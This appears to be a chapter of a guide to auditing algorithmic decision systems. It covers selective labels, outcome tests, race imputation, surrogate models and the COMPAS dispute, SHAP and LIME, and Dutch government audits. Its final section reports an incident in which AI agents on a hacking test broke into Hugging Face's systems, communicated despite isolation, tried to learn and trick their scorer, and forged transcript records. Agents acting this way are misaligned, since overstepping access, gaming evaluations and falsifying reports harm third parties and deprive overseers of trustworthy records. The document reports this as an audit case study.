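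A common shortcut is to assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the file, a possibility that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats as a central complication. If a loan officer refused people who seemed evasive in the interview, the shortcut makes the rejected group look safer than it was. The shortcut also requires the bank to have approved some applicants of every kind. If it has never lent to anyone under 21, reweighting its data can't show how they would repay.

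*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything relevant. It proposes using cases where experts consistently agree. If every expert would reject an applicant, the analyst may record a bad outcome for that applicant. This may be sensible for a diagnosis, but it is risky in an audit for discrimination because experts who share a prejudice will also agree.

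### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. Suppose the bank assigns applications to its loan officers by rota. A strict officer handles the 1,000 applicants above, and a lenient officer handles another 1,000, approves 900, and sees 120 default. By the same arithmetic, the default rate for all the lenient officer's applicants lies between 12% and 22%. The rota gives both officers the same mix of people, apart from chance, so this range also applies to the strict officer's applicants and replaces the earlier range of 6% to 46%.

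The auditor can draw a stronger conclusion if she assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. The lenient officer's 300 extra approvals then account for the 60 extra defaults, a rate of 20%. If the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused are at least that risky, they would add at least 20 defaults, raising the lower limit to 14%.

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to compare an algorithm with bail judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes their method, called contraction, and their finding that algorithms could outperform some judges. In the loan example, the auditor takes the 900 people the lenient officer approved and removes the 300 whom the tool scores as riskiest. That leaves 600, the same number the strict officer approved, and the bank has outcomes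 for all of them. If 45 defaulted, the tool did better than the strict officer, who had 60 defaults. Kleinberg and colleagues applied similar reasoning to bail decisions in New York City in 2018.

The comparison slightly flatters the tool, because the lenient officer had already removed 100 applicants whom the tool might have approved. It also needs two assumptions that the auditor should check:

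- The assignment must be as good as random. If the bank sends difficult applications to its senior staff, the officers' applicants differ.
- The officers must affect repayment only by approving or refusing. If the lenient officer also offers lower interest rates, her borrowers may repay more often for that reason.

When one program applies the same cut-off to everybody, an auditor can't compare lenient decision-makers with strict ones to learn how rejected applicants would have fared. A past change in the cut-off may serve instead, if the applicants didn't change at the same time. Otherwise the organisation can approve a small random sample of people below the cut-off and record what happens. A bank can estimate what that experiment would cost, but a court could hardly release defendants at random. When none of this is possible, an auditor can still report a range of estimates that allows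 for unrecorded reasons behind past decisions, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does for predictive tools.

### Outcome tests

Another approach, the outcome test, uses only the outcomes that exist. The economist Gary Becker suggested comparing success rates among the people selected. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be demanding more of Black applicants. If police searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion. The test appeals to auditors because they don't need to know everything the decision-maker knew.

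An outcome test can still wrongly indicate that a fair decision-maker is biased. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine that each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance, regardless of race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, so the test indicates bias against Black drivers where there is none. Discrimination here would mean using a different search threshold for each race, but the success rate is an average over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

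Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate police search thresholds from 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Their threshold test fits a model in which officers search a driver when the chance of finding contraband exceeds a threshold that may differ by race and department.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar for a search |
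|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test points to bias against all three minority groups, but the threshold test estimates similar search thresholds for Asian and white drivers. In Raleigh, the two tests reach opposite conclusions. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%), which suggests bias against Black drivers.

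The threshold test depends heavily on its assumptions because it has three unknowns for each race in each department (the bar and two numbers describing the spread of risk) but only two observed rates. To estimate all three, the model assumes a particular family of curves and a fixed relationship between races and departments. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024), the latter of whom helped invent the threshold test, acknowledge that its estimates are sensitive to the form of the model.

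They propose a simpler rule, which is to conclude that a bank discriminates against a group only if it approves that group less often and the group's borrowers repay more often. They prove that this is correct if the ratio between the two groups' risk curves always rises, or always falls, as the chance of repayment increases. Without that condition, both signs can appear even when the bank does not discriminate. In one example, a bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, who repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, who repay 67% of the time. The second group appears to face a higher bar only because its risks are more spread out.

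Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law-school admissions, bail and police stops. They applied the rule to 2.8 million stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. For lending, however, they could check the condition only with repayment data from people who had received loans, so selective labels limit this check too.

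The combined rule is often inconclusive, which is one of its merits. DUO selected students with a non-European background far more often than others, but it also found misuse more often when it visited them at home. These results conflict, so an auditor using the rule could not conclude either that DUO discriminated or that it did not.

### Asking, linking or guessing

An auditor who lacks data on a protected attribute has three remedies, and the most accurate may not be available.

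| | Main source of error | Privacy | Legal and practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | People who decline to answer may differ from the rest | People choose what to disclose, but someone must store it | US law restricts the question for most non-mortgage credit |
| Linkage to official data | Failed matches and official categories that don't fit | An outside body can return only group totals | Requires a body that has the data and may share it |
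| Imputation, such as BISG | Mistakes related to income, place and marriage | Nobody has to answer, but the auditor creates a racial guess about each named person | Needs suitable name tables, and its legal weight is uncertain |

Researchers judge the other methods against self-reported data, which US lenders have had some freedom to collect. Chen and colleagues note that lenders could invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, for compliance checks only. Applicants may not trust that their answers will be used only for that purpose. If many decline, the auditor can bound the result by assigning those who did not answer to whichever group would change it most, as with the missing loan outcomes.

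Linkage is usually preferable where a statistics office can do it, as in the DUO audit. Imputation is the fallback, but it is hard outside the United States. *ℓBISG* (2026) points out that few countries have tables of surnames by race, and offers a version of imputation that uses lists of names associated with each group. Wherever possible, an auditor should ask a random sample of the audited population for their race and measure the imputation errors, because error rates for North Carolina voters are a poor guide to those for car loan applicants in Ohio.

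Disparity estimates based on inferred race carry less legal weight in the United States than they did at the time of the Ally case. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that fair-lending guidelines have told bank examiners to consider proxies for race where lenders don't report it. But the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing claims based on unequal effects, in line with the CFPB and other federal agencies, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Two organisations sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 for eliminating or narrowing three protections in its fair-lending rules, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a statement from one of the groups representing them. Some states are moving the other way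 on insurance. Xin and colleagues cite a draft testing framework in Colorado and guidance in New York, both of which contemplate inferring race.

### Stating the assumptions in the opinion

An auditor should report an estimate together with the assumptions behind it. For the two neighbourhoods, she could write that the approval gap is 18 points if applicants from the same neighbourhood had the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and that without this assumption it could be anything from 14 points in favour of group B to 94 in favour of group A. Reporting the 18 points alone would be misleading. If she states the assumption, the lender or a critic can produce evidence on whether approval rates differed between groups within each neighbourhood.

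A confidence interval covers only the error from having a limited sample. With a million applicants, it could be a fraction of a point wide around an estimate that is wrong by eight points. The auditor needs to report both the interval and the wider range that doesn't rely on the assumption, and to base the verdict on the wider range unless she can defend the assumption. If a rule allowed a gap of 5 points, she could clear the lender only if the whole range lay within 5 points of zero, and find a violation only if the whole range lay outside those limits. The records from these two neighbourhoods support neither verdict.

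## Inferring the decision rule from inputs and outputs

An auditor who finds a disparity usually wants to know what rule produced it. If a hiring tool rejects more women than men, it may penalise employment gaps, part-time work or something else more common on women's résumés. When the vendor won't disclose the rule, the auditor can build a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to the tool's inputs and outputs to approximate its rule.

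To approximate an employer's scoring tool, an auditor first collects cases and their scores, either by querying the tool or from the employer's files. She then chooses a form that people can read, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs or a short decision tree, and uses a computer to fit it as closely as possible to the tool's scores. The fitted model is called a surrogate. Because it is fitted to the tool's scores rather than to people's later job performance, a good surrogate also reproduces the tool's mistakes.

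Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the tool, and the auditor should measure it on cases she did not use to fit the surrogate. For decisions, a common measure is the share of cases on which the two agree. For scores, it is often the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of the surrogate's errors. Agreement is misleading when one decision is much more common than the other. If the tool rejects 90% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone has 90% fidelity but explains nothing, so the auditor should also report agreement separately for applicants the tool selected and those it rejected.

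### Different rules that fit the same records

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be wrong about the rule. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with an employment gap and nobody else, and that gaps are far more common among women (the numbers exaggerate this for clarity):

| | Applicants | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a gap | 90 | 90 |
| Women without a gap | 10 | 0 |
| Men with a gap | 10 | 10 |
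| Men without a gap | 90 | 0 |

If the files record sex but not gaps, the best surrogate is "reject women". It agrees with the tool on 180 of 200 applicants, or 90%, although the tool doesn't use sex. Conversely, if a tool did reject women and the files recorded only gaps, the surrogate "reject people with gaps" would also agree with the tool on 90% of applicants, and sex discrimination would look like a policy on gaps.

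An auditor who has both variables can tell the two rules apart only because 20 applicants don't fit the pattern. If every woman had a gap and no man did, both rules would fit perfectly, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Statisticians call such a rule unidentified. An auditor who can query the tool can submit made-up applicants who break the pattern, such as a woman without a gap. The outsiders who studied the US reoffending score COMPAS couldn't do this because they had only records.

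### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

US judges, probation officers and parole officers use COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants, and it explained its analysis in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations.

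COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending, because the company's guide said that such scores get more attention from supervision agencies. These are the results for people with two years of records:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
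| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored medium or high among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored low among those arrested again (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share arrested again among those scored medium or high (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two error rates. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both races, and the last row largely supports this. In both groups, about six in ten people with a medium or high score were arrested again. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a response to ProPublica's article, also concluded that the reporters had failed to show racial bias.

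Northpointe also objected that combining medium and high scores had inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity was larger when it counted only high scores. By that count, Black defendants who were not arrested again were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

They also wrongly claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own table shows that, among defendants with higher scores, 59% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants reoffended. They relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score multiplies the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was larger for white defendants (2.23 against 1.61), but their odds were lower to begin with.

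### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe's claim and ProPublica's can both be true for the same reason that the calibrated hiring tool in the earlier example had unequal error rates. Here p is the prevalence of reoffending in a group, PPV is precision and FNR is the miss rate. Among people the tool flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. The tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, and there are p/(1 − p) reoffenders for every person who doesn't reoffend. Multiplying the three gives the number of wrong flags per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate:

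FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

A tool can have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate in two groups but different false positive rates if prevalence differs. Suppose the PPV is 0.6, the false negative rate is 0.4, and each group has 1,000 people. In the group with a prevalence of 0.5, the tool correctly flags 300 of 500 reoffenders. A PPV of 0.6 means that it also flags 200 of the 500 others, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the group with a prevalence of 0.3, it correctly flags 180 of 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of about 17%.

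Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable in Broward County, because precision was about the same for both races but prevalence differed. If both races had the precision (0.61) and miss rate (0.37) that ProPublica found for all defendants, the false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in prevalence alone would therefore produce a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with the actual 21. A tool with equal precision could instead have equal false positive rates, but it would then flag Black reoffenders only about 61% as often as white reoffenders.

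Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or prevalence is equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's estimates.

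The error rates therefore can't show that the formula treats race as a risk factor. Equal precision can't show that the tool is fair either, because both sides measured arrests rather than offences. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the 12-point difference in prevalence comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups would overstate Black defendants' risk of offending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reported an important problem in the two-year arrest datasets, which many other researchers have used.

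### Reconstructing the effect of age

ProPublica's second argument was an inference about the rule itself. The reporters fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants, predicting a medium or high score from race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get such a score than white defendants who were alike on the other measures. This conclusion depends on the regression including the right inputs in the right form.

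In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) disputed the form of the scoring rule. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the violence score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales built from questionnaire answers and criminal history. The researchers had most of the criminal-history items but none of the 12 answers about work and education. An ordinary surrogate model would have attributed some of the effect of those answers to the available inputs that correlated with them.

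They tried to avoid this by looking only at the lowest scores. If every input other than the two ages can only raise the score, then the lowest score at each age should belong to someone with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to everything else. The lower edge of a plot of scores against age then shows the contribution of age alone. If the score followed the guide's formula exactly, that edge would be a straight line.

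Each extra year of age lowered the raw violence score (the number Northpointe converts to the 1–10 scale) by about 0.205 points up to age 22, 0.070 up to about 34, 0.040 up to 48 and 0.026 after that. The researchers fitted this curve to only 92 people. They also had to assume that most ages included someone with the least risky answers, which they couldn't check for the subscales they had no data on.

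ProPublica's regression had put everyone into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. On the researchers' reconstruction of the general reoffending score, a 25-year-old scores about 0.9 raw points more than a 45-year-old because of age alone, yet the regression treated them as the same age. If Black defendants in the middle group were younger on average, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race, just as the surrogate in the hiring example attributed the effect of gaps to sex. (In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin and colleagues had wrongly said that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age.)

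This makes the 45% figure unreliable, but it doesn't show that the true figure is zero. When Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data, they also found a large race effect. They then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the RMSE of their best model only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

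However, a small change in fidelity can reflect a sizeable effect. If the whole improvement came from a constant difference in scores between two equally large groups, that difference would be √(0.521² − 0.506²)/0.5, or about 0.25 raw points. On the researchers' curve, that is as much as the score changes over four years of age for a defendant in their twenties. Such a difference still wouldn't show that the formula uses race, because the missing answers about work, education and drug use could also produce it.

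Other reconstructions have the same difficulty. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes one by the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who attributed roughly 60% of the violence score to age. Rudin and colleagues object that this model used the same limited data, so its estimate for age could include the effects of unrecorded answers that vary with age.

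### The company's answer

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as saying that the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the description was an equation, and took the reply as a sign that the score may indeed depend nonlinearly on age.

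More damagingly, the company pointed out that COMPAS counts past arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. They had found that criminal history seemed to matter surprisingly little, but when they switched to arrests, the lower edge of the plot became somewhat clearer, so that finding may have come partly from using the wrong input. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant also corrected the claim that COMPAS predicts risk from 137 inputs, stating that most of these measure a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26.

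Neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues could check whether the missing questionnaire answers explained the racial gap, or compare their model with the formula. The company had the formula, but outsiders could not verify the shape of the age curve from the quoted passages of its reply. Jackson and Mendoza said that every agency using the tool had full access to its variables and logic, but Rudin and colleagues noted that this doesn't help the defendant. Nobody on either side knew who had reoffended without being arrested.

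This uncertainty also affects individual cases. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have entered his record wrongly, or the formula may have worked as intended on answers the researchers never saw. They also describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score.

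### Explanations of single decisions

Auditors can also fit a surrogate around one decision. LIME, a widely used method, makes thousands of altered copies of an application and gets the tool's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the application's features to these outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the feature weights as the explanation.

SHAP, the main alternative, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the average output, reveals the applicant's characteristics one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. It then averages each characteristic's changes over every possible order to get its contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average.

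In the hiring example, the tool rejects half of all applicants but always rejects a woman with a gap, so SHAP divides the difference of 50 percentage points between her sex and her gap. Some versions fill in the unrevealed characteristic at random from the whole applicant pool. They assign all 50 points to the gap, which matches the rule. Other versions fill it in from applicants who share the characteristic already revealed. If her sex is revealed first, the chance of rejection rises from 50% to 90%, and revealing the gap then raises it to 100%. If the gap is revealed first, the chance rises from 50% to 100%, and revealing her sex adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, the gap gets 30 points and her sex gets 20, although the tool never uses sex.

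Both results are correct Shapley values, but only the first describes what the tool uses. An auditor who receives a SHAP chart from a vendor therefore needs to know how the software filled in the missing values.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes model that estimated a 30-year-old patient's risk at 23.5%. The patient's age raised the estimate according to SHAP, but lowered it according to the paper's own method, which measures how well each characteristic predicts the model's output. Both methods may be right, because they define importance differently, but a patient who saw only one chart would not know that they disagreed.

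Rawal and colleagues also tested how well explanations matched the passages that people had marked as important in court judgments. SHAP scored 0.74, LIME 0.62 and their own method 0.77, where 1 is perfect and random highlighting scored 0.47. A high score shows that people find an explanation plausible, which is weak evidence that the model relied on the same passages.

Explaining a single decision can also take more queries than an auditor is able to send. SHAP uses about 500 by default and LIME about 5,000. Auditors who can't send that many often build a copy of the system and explain the copy instead. Rawal and colleagues found that the explanations varied with the copy, so a vendor can dispute them.

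LIME's explanations can also vary greatly for the same decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared the two methods on synthetic data and found SHAP more stable. But a stable explanation can still be false, and a vendor can deliberately make it so. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that in 2020 Slack and colleagues built models that made both methods produce arbitrary explanations. The altered copies often look unlike real applications, so a vendor can apply one rule to real people and a harmless one to the copies. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes models of this kind that decide entirely by a protected attribute, while SHAP or LIME ranks an irrelevant feature as most important.

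*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an explanation offered as proof of fairness is "evidence only that the explanation was generated". That is about right for a chart supplied by a vendor, but it understates the value of one that an auditor produces and then checks. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) suggests a way to check. It found that the size of the attributions did not identify which hiring decisions had changed, so its method alters the proxies for protected attributes and observes how the decision responds. If LIME attributes a rejection to an applicant's employment gap, the auditor can fill the gap and resubmit the résumé, which takes one query beyond the 5,000 used to generate the explanation.

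## What documents can show, and how auditors check them

Part of the COMPAS dispute was about one equation in a guide for practitioners, which the company later called an informal description. A dated technical document containing the real formula would have settled that part of the dispute.

Outputs rarely reveal why someone built a system in a particular way or what staff did with it afterwards. The organisation's files may, if the auditor knows which to ask for:

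| What the auditor needs to know | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Impact assessment, model card | Whether a care programme exists to save money or to help the sickest |
| Target variable | Technical file | That the hospital's tool predicted costs |
| Data sources | Technical file, contracts with data suppliers | The 15 pieces of data behind Amsterdam's welfare model |
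| Reason for the threshold | Test logs, minutes of the launch decision | Why the employer chose 0.5 |
| Version history | Change log in the technical file | Which version scored an applicant in March |
| Complaints | Incident records, appeal files | How many accused students challenged DUO |
| Rules for human override | Staff instructions, decision log | DUO's exemption for student houses |

A model card is a short standard description of a trained model, including its intended uses and its test results for different groups. In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down whom a system could harm and how it plans to prevent that. The technical file is the engineers' record of the design, data and changes. Test logs list what they tested, when and with what result. Contracts matter most when a vendor runs the system, because they determine what the customer may inspect. Incident records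 cover failures and complaints after launch.

### An audit from inside the company

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, many of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which sets out an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before a product launches. They borrowed from industries with longer audit traditions, such as aerospace and medical devices. The process has five stages, each of which leaves documents behind:

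1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they work out who built which part and who will be affected, interview staff, and start a list of possible failures.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the development records against a checklist, including model cards and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
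5. Reflection: they compare the results with what the company said it expected, agree on remedies, and file everything as a history of the design.

Auditors who first write down a product's purpose and the harms they fear can't easily choose tests later that the product happens to pass. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, so an outsider who receives the file a year later has to decide how much of it to believe.

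### Checking a claim against its source

Suppose the vendor of the warehouse hiring tool supplies a model card that reports an impact ratio of 0.83 for women, based on 12,000 applicants. The auditor first asks which test produced the figure and traces it from the card through the test report and the log to the data. If she can trace it only to a sales presentation, she has no evidence for it beyond the vendor's claim.

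Next she recomputes the vendor's figure. According to the log, the tool selected 2,400 of 6,000 men (40%) and 1,980 of 6,000 women (33%), which gives a ratio of 0.83, as the vendor reported. She then compares the 12,000 applications scored with the 12,600 received. The vendor had left out 600 applicants whose résumés the software failed to read, 500 of them women. None of the 600 got an interview. Including them lowers the selection rates to 39.3% for men and 30.5% for women, and the ratio to 0.77.

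The vendor also states that a recruiter reviews every rejection. To check this, the auditor draws 60 rejections at random from the log and looks for a sign that someone opened each file. She doesn't let the vendor pick the examples, since it is likely to pick its best. If all 60 files show such a sign, she can say with 95% confidence, using the 3/n rule, that fewer than about 5% of logged rejections lack one. She should also take a sample of applications from the employer's inbox and look for them in the log, because a sample drawn from the log can't reveal people whom the log omits.

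A recruiter may open a file without really reviewing it, so the auditor asks the recruiter, the recruiter's manager and the vendor's engineer what happens to an applicant who scores 0.49. She interviews them separately because the recruiter might well agree with the manager if they were interviewed together. If the manager describes a careful second look and the recruiter admits to clicking through, the recruiter is not following the written rule.

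Missing records can be as informative as the ones an auditor receives. If the test reports are numbered 1, 2 and 5, she should ask about tests 3 and 4, in case the tool failed them. A tool that has rejected thousands of people without a recorded complaint may be very good, or the applicants may not know it exists.

Last, she compares dates. If the vendor tested version 3.2 in June and released version 3.4 in August, the test is weak evidence about someone rejected in September. She also checks when each document was written, because an impact assessment written a week after her first letter can't show what the vendor considered before launch.

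### Nine Dutch government algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the country's national audit office, reviewed nine algorithms, largely through documents and interviews. Its full report is *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The court had written its own criteria a year earlier because the government had none. They cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles attached to each. Every criterion pairs a risk with a question. For the risk that a model stops working in practice, the question is whether anyone monitors its output.

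The court chose algorithms that were in use, strongly affected people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems, so its results can't be generalised to the whole government. Seven of the nine were technically simple algorithms, such as decision trees and database matches.

The auditors asked each organisation to explain, with documents, how it limited each risk. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They sent the ratings to the organisation, considered its reply and any further documents, and rated again. An ineffective safeguard counted as a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced that risk. One high risk on an important point was enough to fail the algorithm.

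| What the algorithm helps to do | Met the criteria? | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Yes | |
| Match traffic fines to vehicle owners | Yes | |
| Send municipalities signals about people on welfare | Yes | |
| Assess businesses' claims for Covid support | No | IT management |
| Assess claims for housing benefit | No | IT management |
| Assess claims for state pensions | No | IT management |
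| Forecast where and when crime is likely | No | Several, including no bias checks and no privacy assessment |
| Find out whether a migrant is already registered | No | Several, including weak agreements with the supplier |
| Check the quality of passport photos | No | Several, including weak agreements with the supplier and no privacy assessment |

None of the six organisations that failed could show that only authorised staff were able to open or alter the algorithm and its data. If an unknown number of people can change a pension rule, nobody can be sure which rule produced last month's decisions. The court also found that some organisations didn't compare an algorithm's inputs with its outputs, and took the absence of error messages as proof that it had processed everyone. The hiring vendor in the invented example lost 600 applicants in much the same way.

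The agency had outsourced the development and running of the passport photo software under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The agency therefore couldn't check that the software still worked properly, and neither it nor the court knew which variables the software used. The court warned that the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often, but did not establish whether this happened. The government later told parliament that the software checks the size and position of the head, partly from contrasts between pixels. This doesn't settle whether the software rejects some nationalities' photos more often, since contrast can depend on skin tone. An auditor could test this by submitting photos of many different people.

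The same limit applies to bias more generally. Most of the organisations had not checked for it, so the court could conclude only that it couldn't rule bias out.

Meeting the criteria did not prove accuracy either. The welfare signals met them, but in October 2022 the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often municipalities followed up the signals or whether they were correct (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). The government could report, however, that periodic samples of the fitness-to-drive algorithm's decisions had revealed no faults.

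The state secretary for digitisation asked ministries to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether they could responsibly keep using the six algorithms that failed the Netherlands Court of Audit's audit. The officers' answers satisfied her for the time being. This was quick, but officials were vouching for systems in their own departments. In its news release *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the court called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

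The justice ministry disputed that view of the police. It said in the Tweede Kamer document that the court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as effective, and that most of the others were measures the police had taken but not recorded well enough. Both sides could be right, because an unrecorded check may have worked, but an auditor who reads files can't count it. A documentary audit therefore partly measures how well an organisation keeps records.

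The court and the ministry also disagreed about the data behind the crime forecasts. The court feared that heavier past policing of some neighbourhoods would distort the forecasts. The ministry replied that the crime history came mainly from citizens' reports. This answers the concern well for burglary, but less well for drug dealing, which the system also forecasts and victims seldom report. Counting the records by offence and origin would show how much of the data for each offence came from citizens' reports.

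### Systems that nobody listed

An auditor can request documents only on systems she knows about. In 2022 the Dutch government didn't know how many of its algorithms made decisions automatically. Two years later the Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI, and together they reported 433 systems, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). This count may be incomplete because the organisations supplied it themselves. Of the reported systems, 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the systems and had listed only 5% in the official register.

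In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that New York City agencies governed AI in an incomplete and ad hoc way. A follow-up audit found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations by April 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city still had no complete inventory of AI tools and relied on agencies to report which ones they used. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns.

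A city spokesman pointed out that the city's annual report on algorithmic tools, which is separate from its hiring law, had listed a record number of tools in March. A longer list suggests that agencies are reporting more tools, or using more, but it can't show what they left out. An auditor could look for omissions by comparing the list with payments to software suppliers, or by interviewing staff in departments that declared nothing. The city council has also required a new office to assess agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and City Hall had budgeted six posts for it.

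### A six-day investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three external investigators then worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation. It was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

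OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The reason the agents gave most often was that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Such statements are useful but incomplete evidence of what caused the behavior. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, a model's written reasoning never mentioned the race or gender signal that had changed its decisions.

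About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, in which agents had made it appear that a command had produced something it hadn't. The investigators describe the cases they found as small tests that were easy to notice, and they saw no successful edits to the original transcripts. A skilful forgery would have been harder to find, so an auditor needs to compare the transcripts with a second record that the agents couldn't access, such as network logs.

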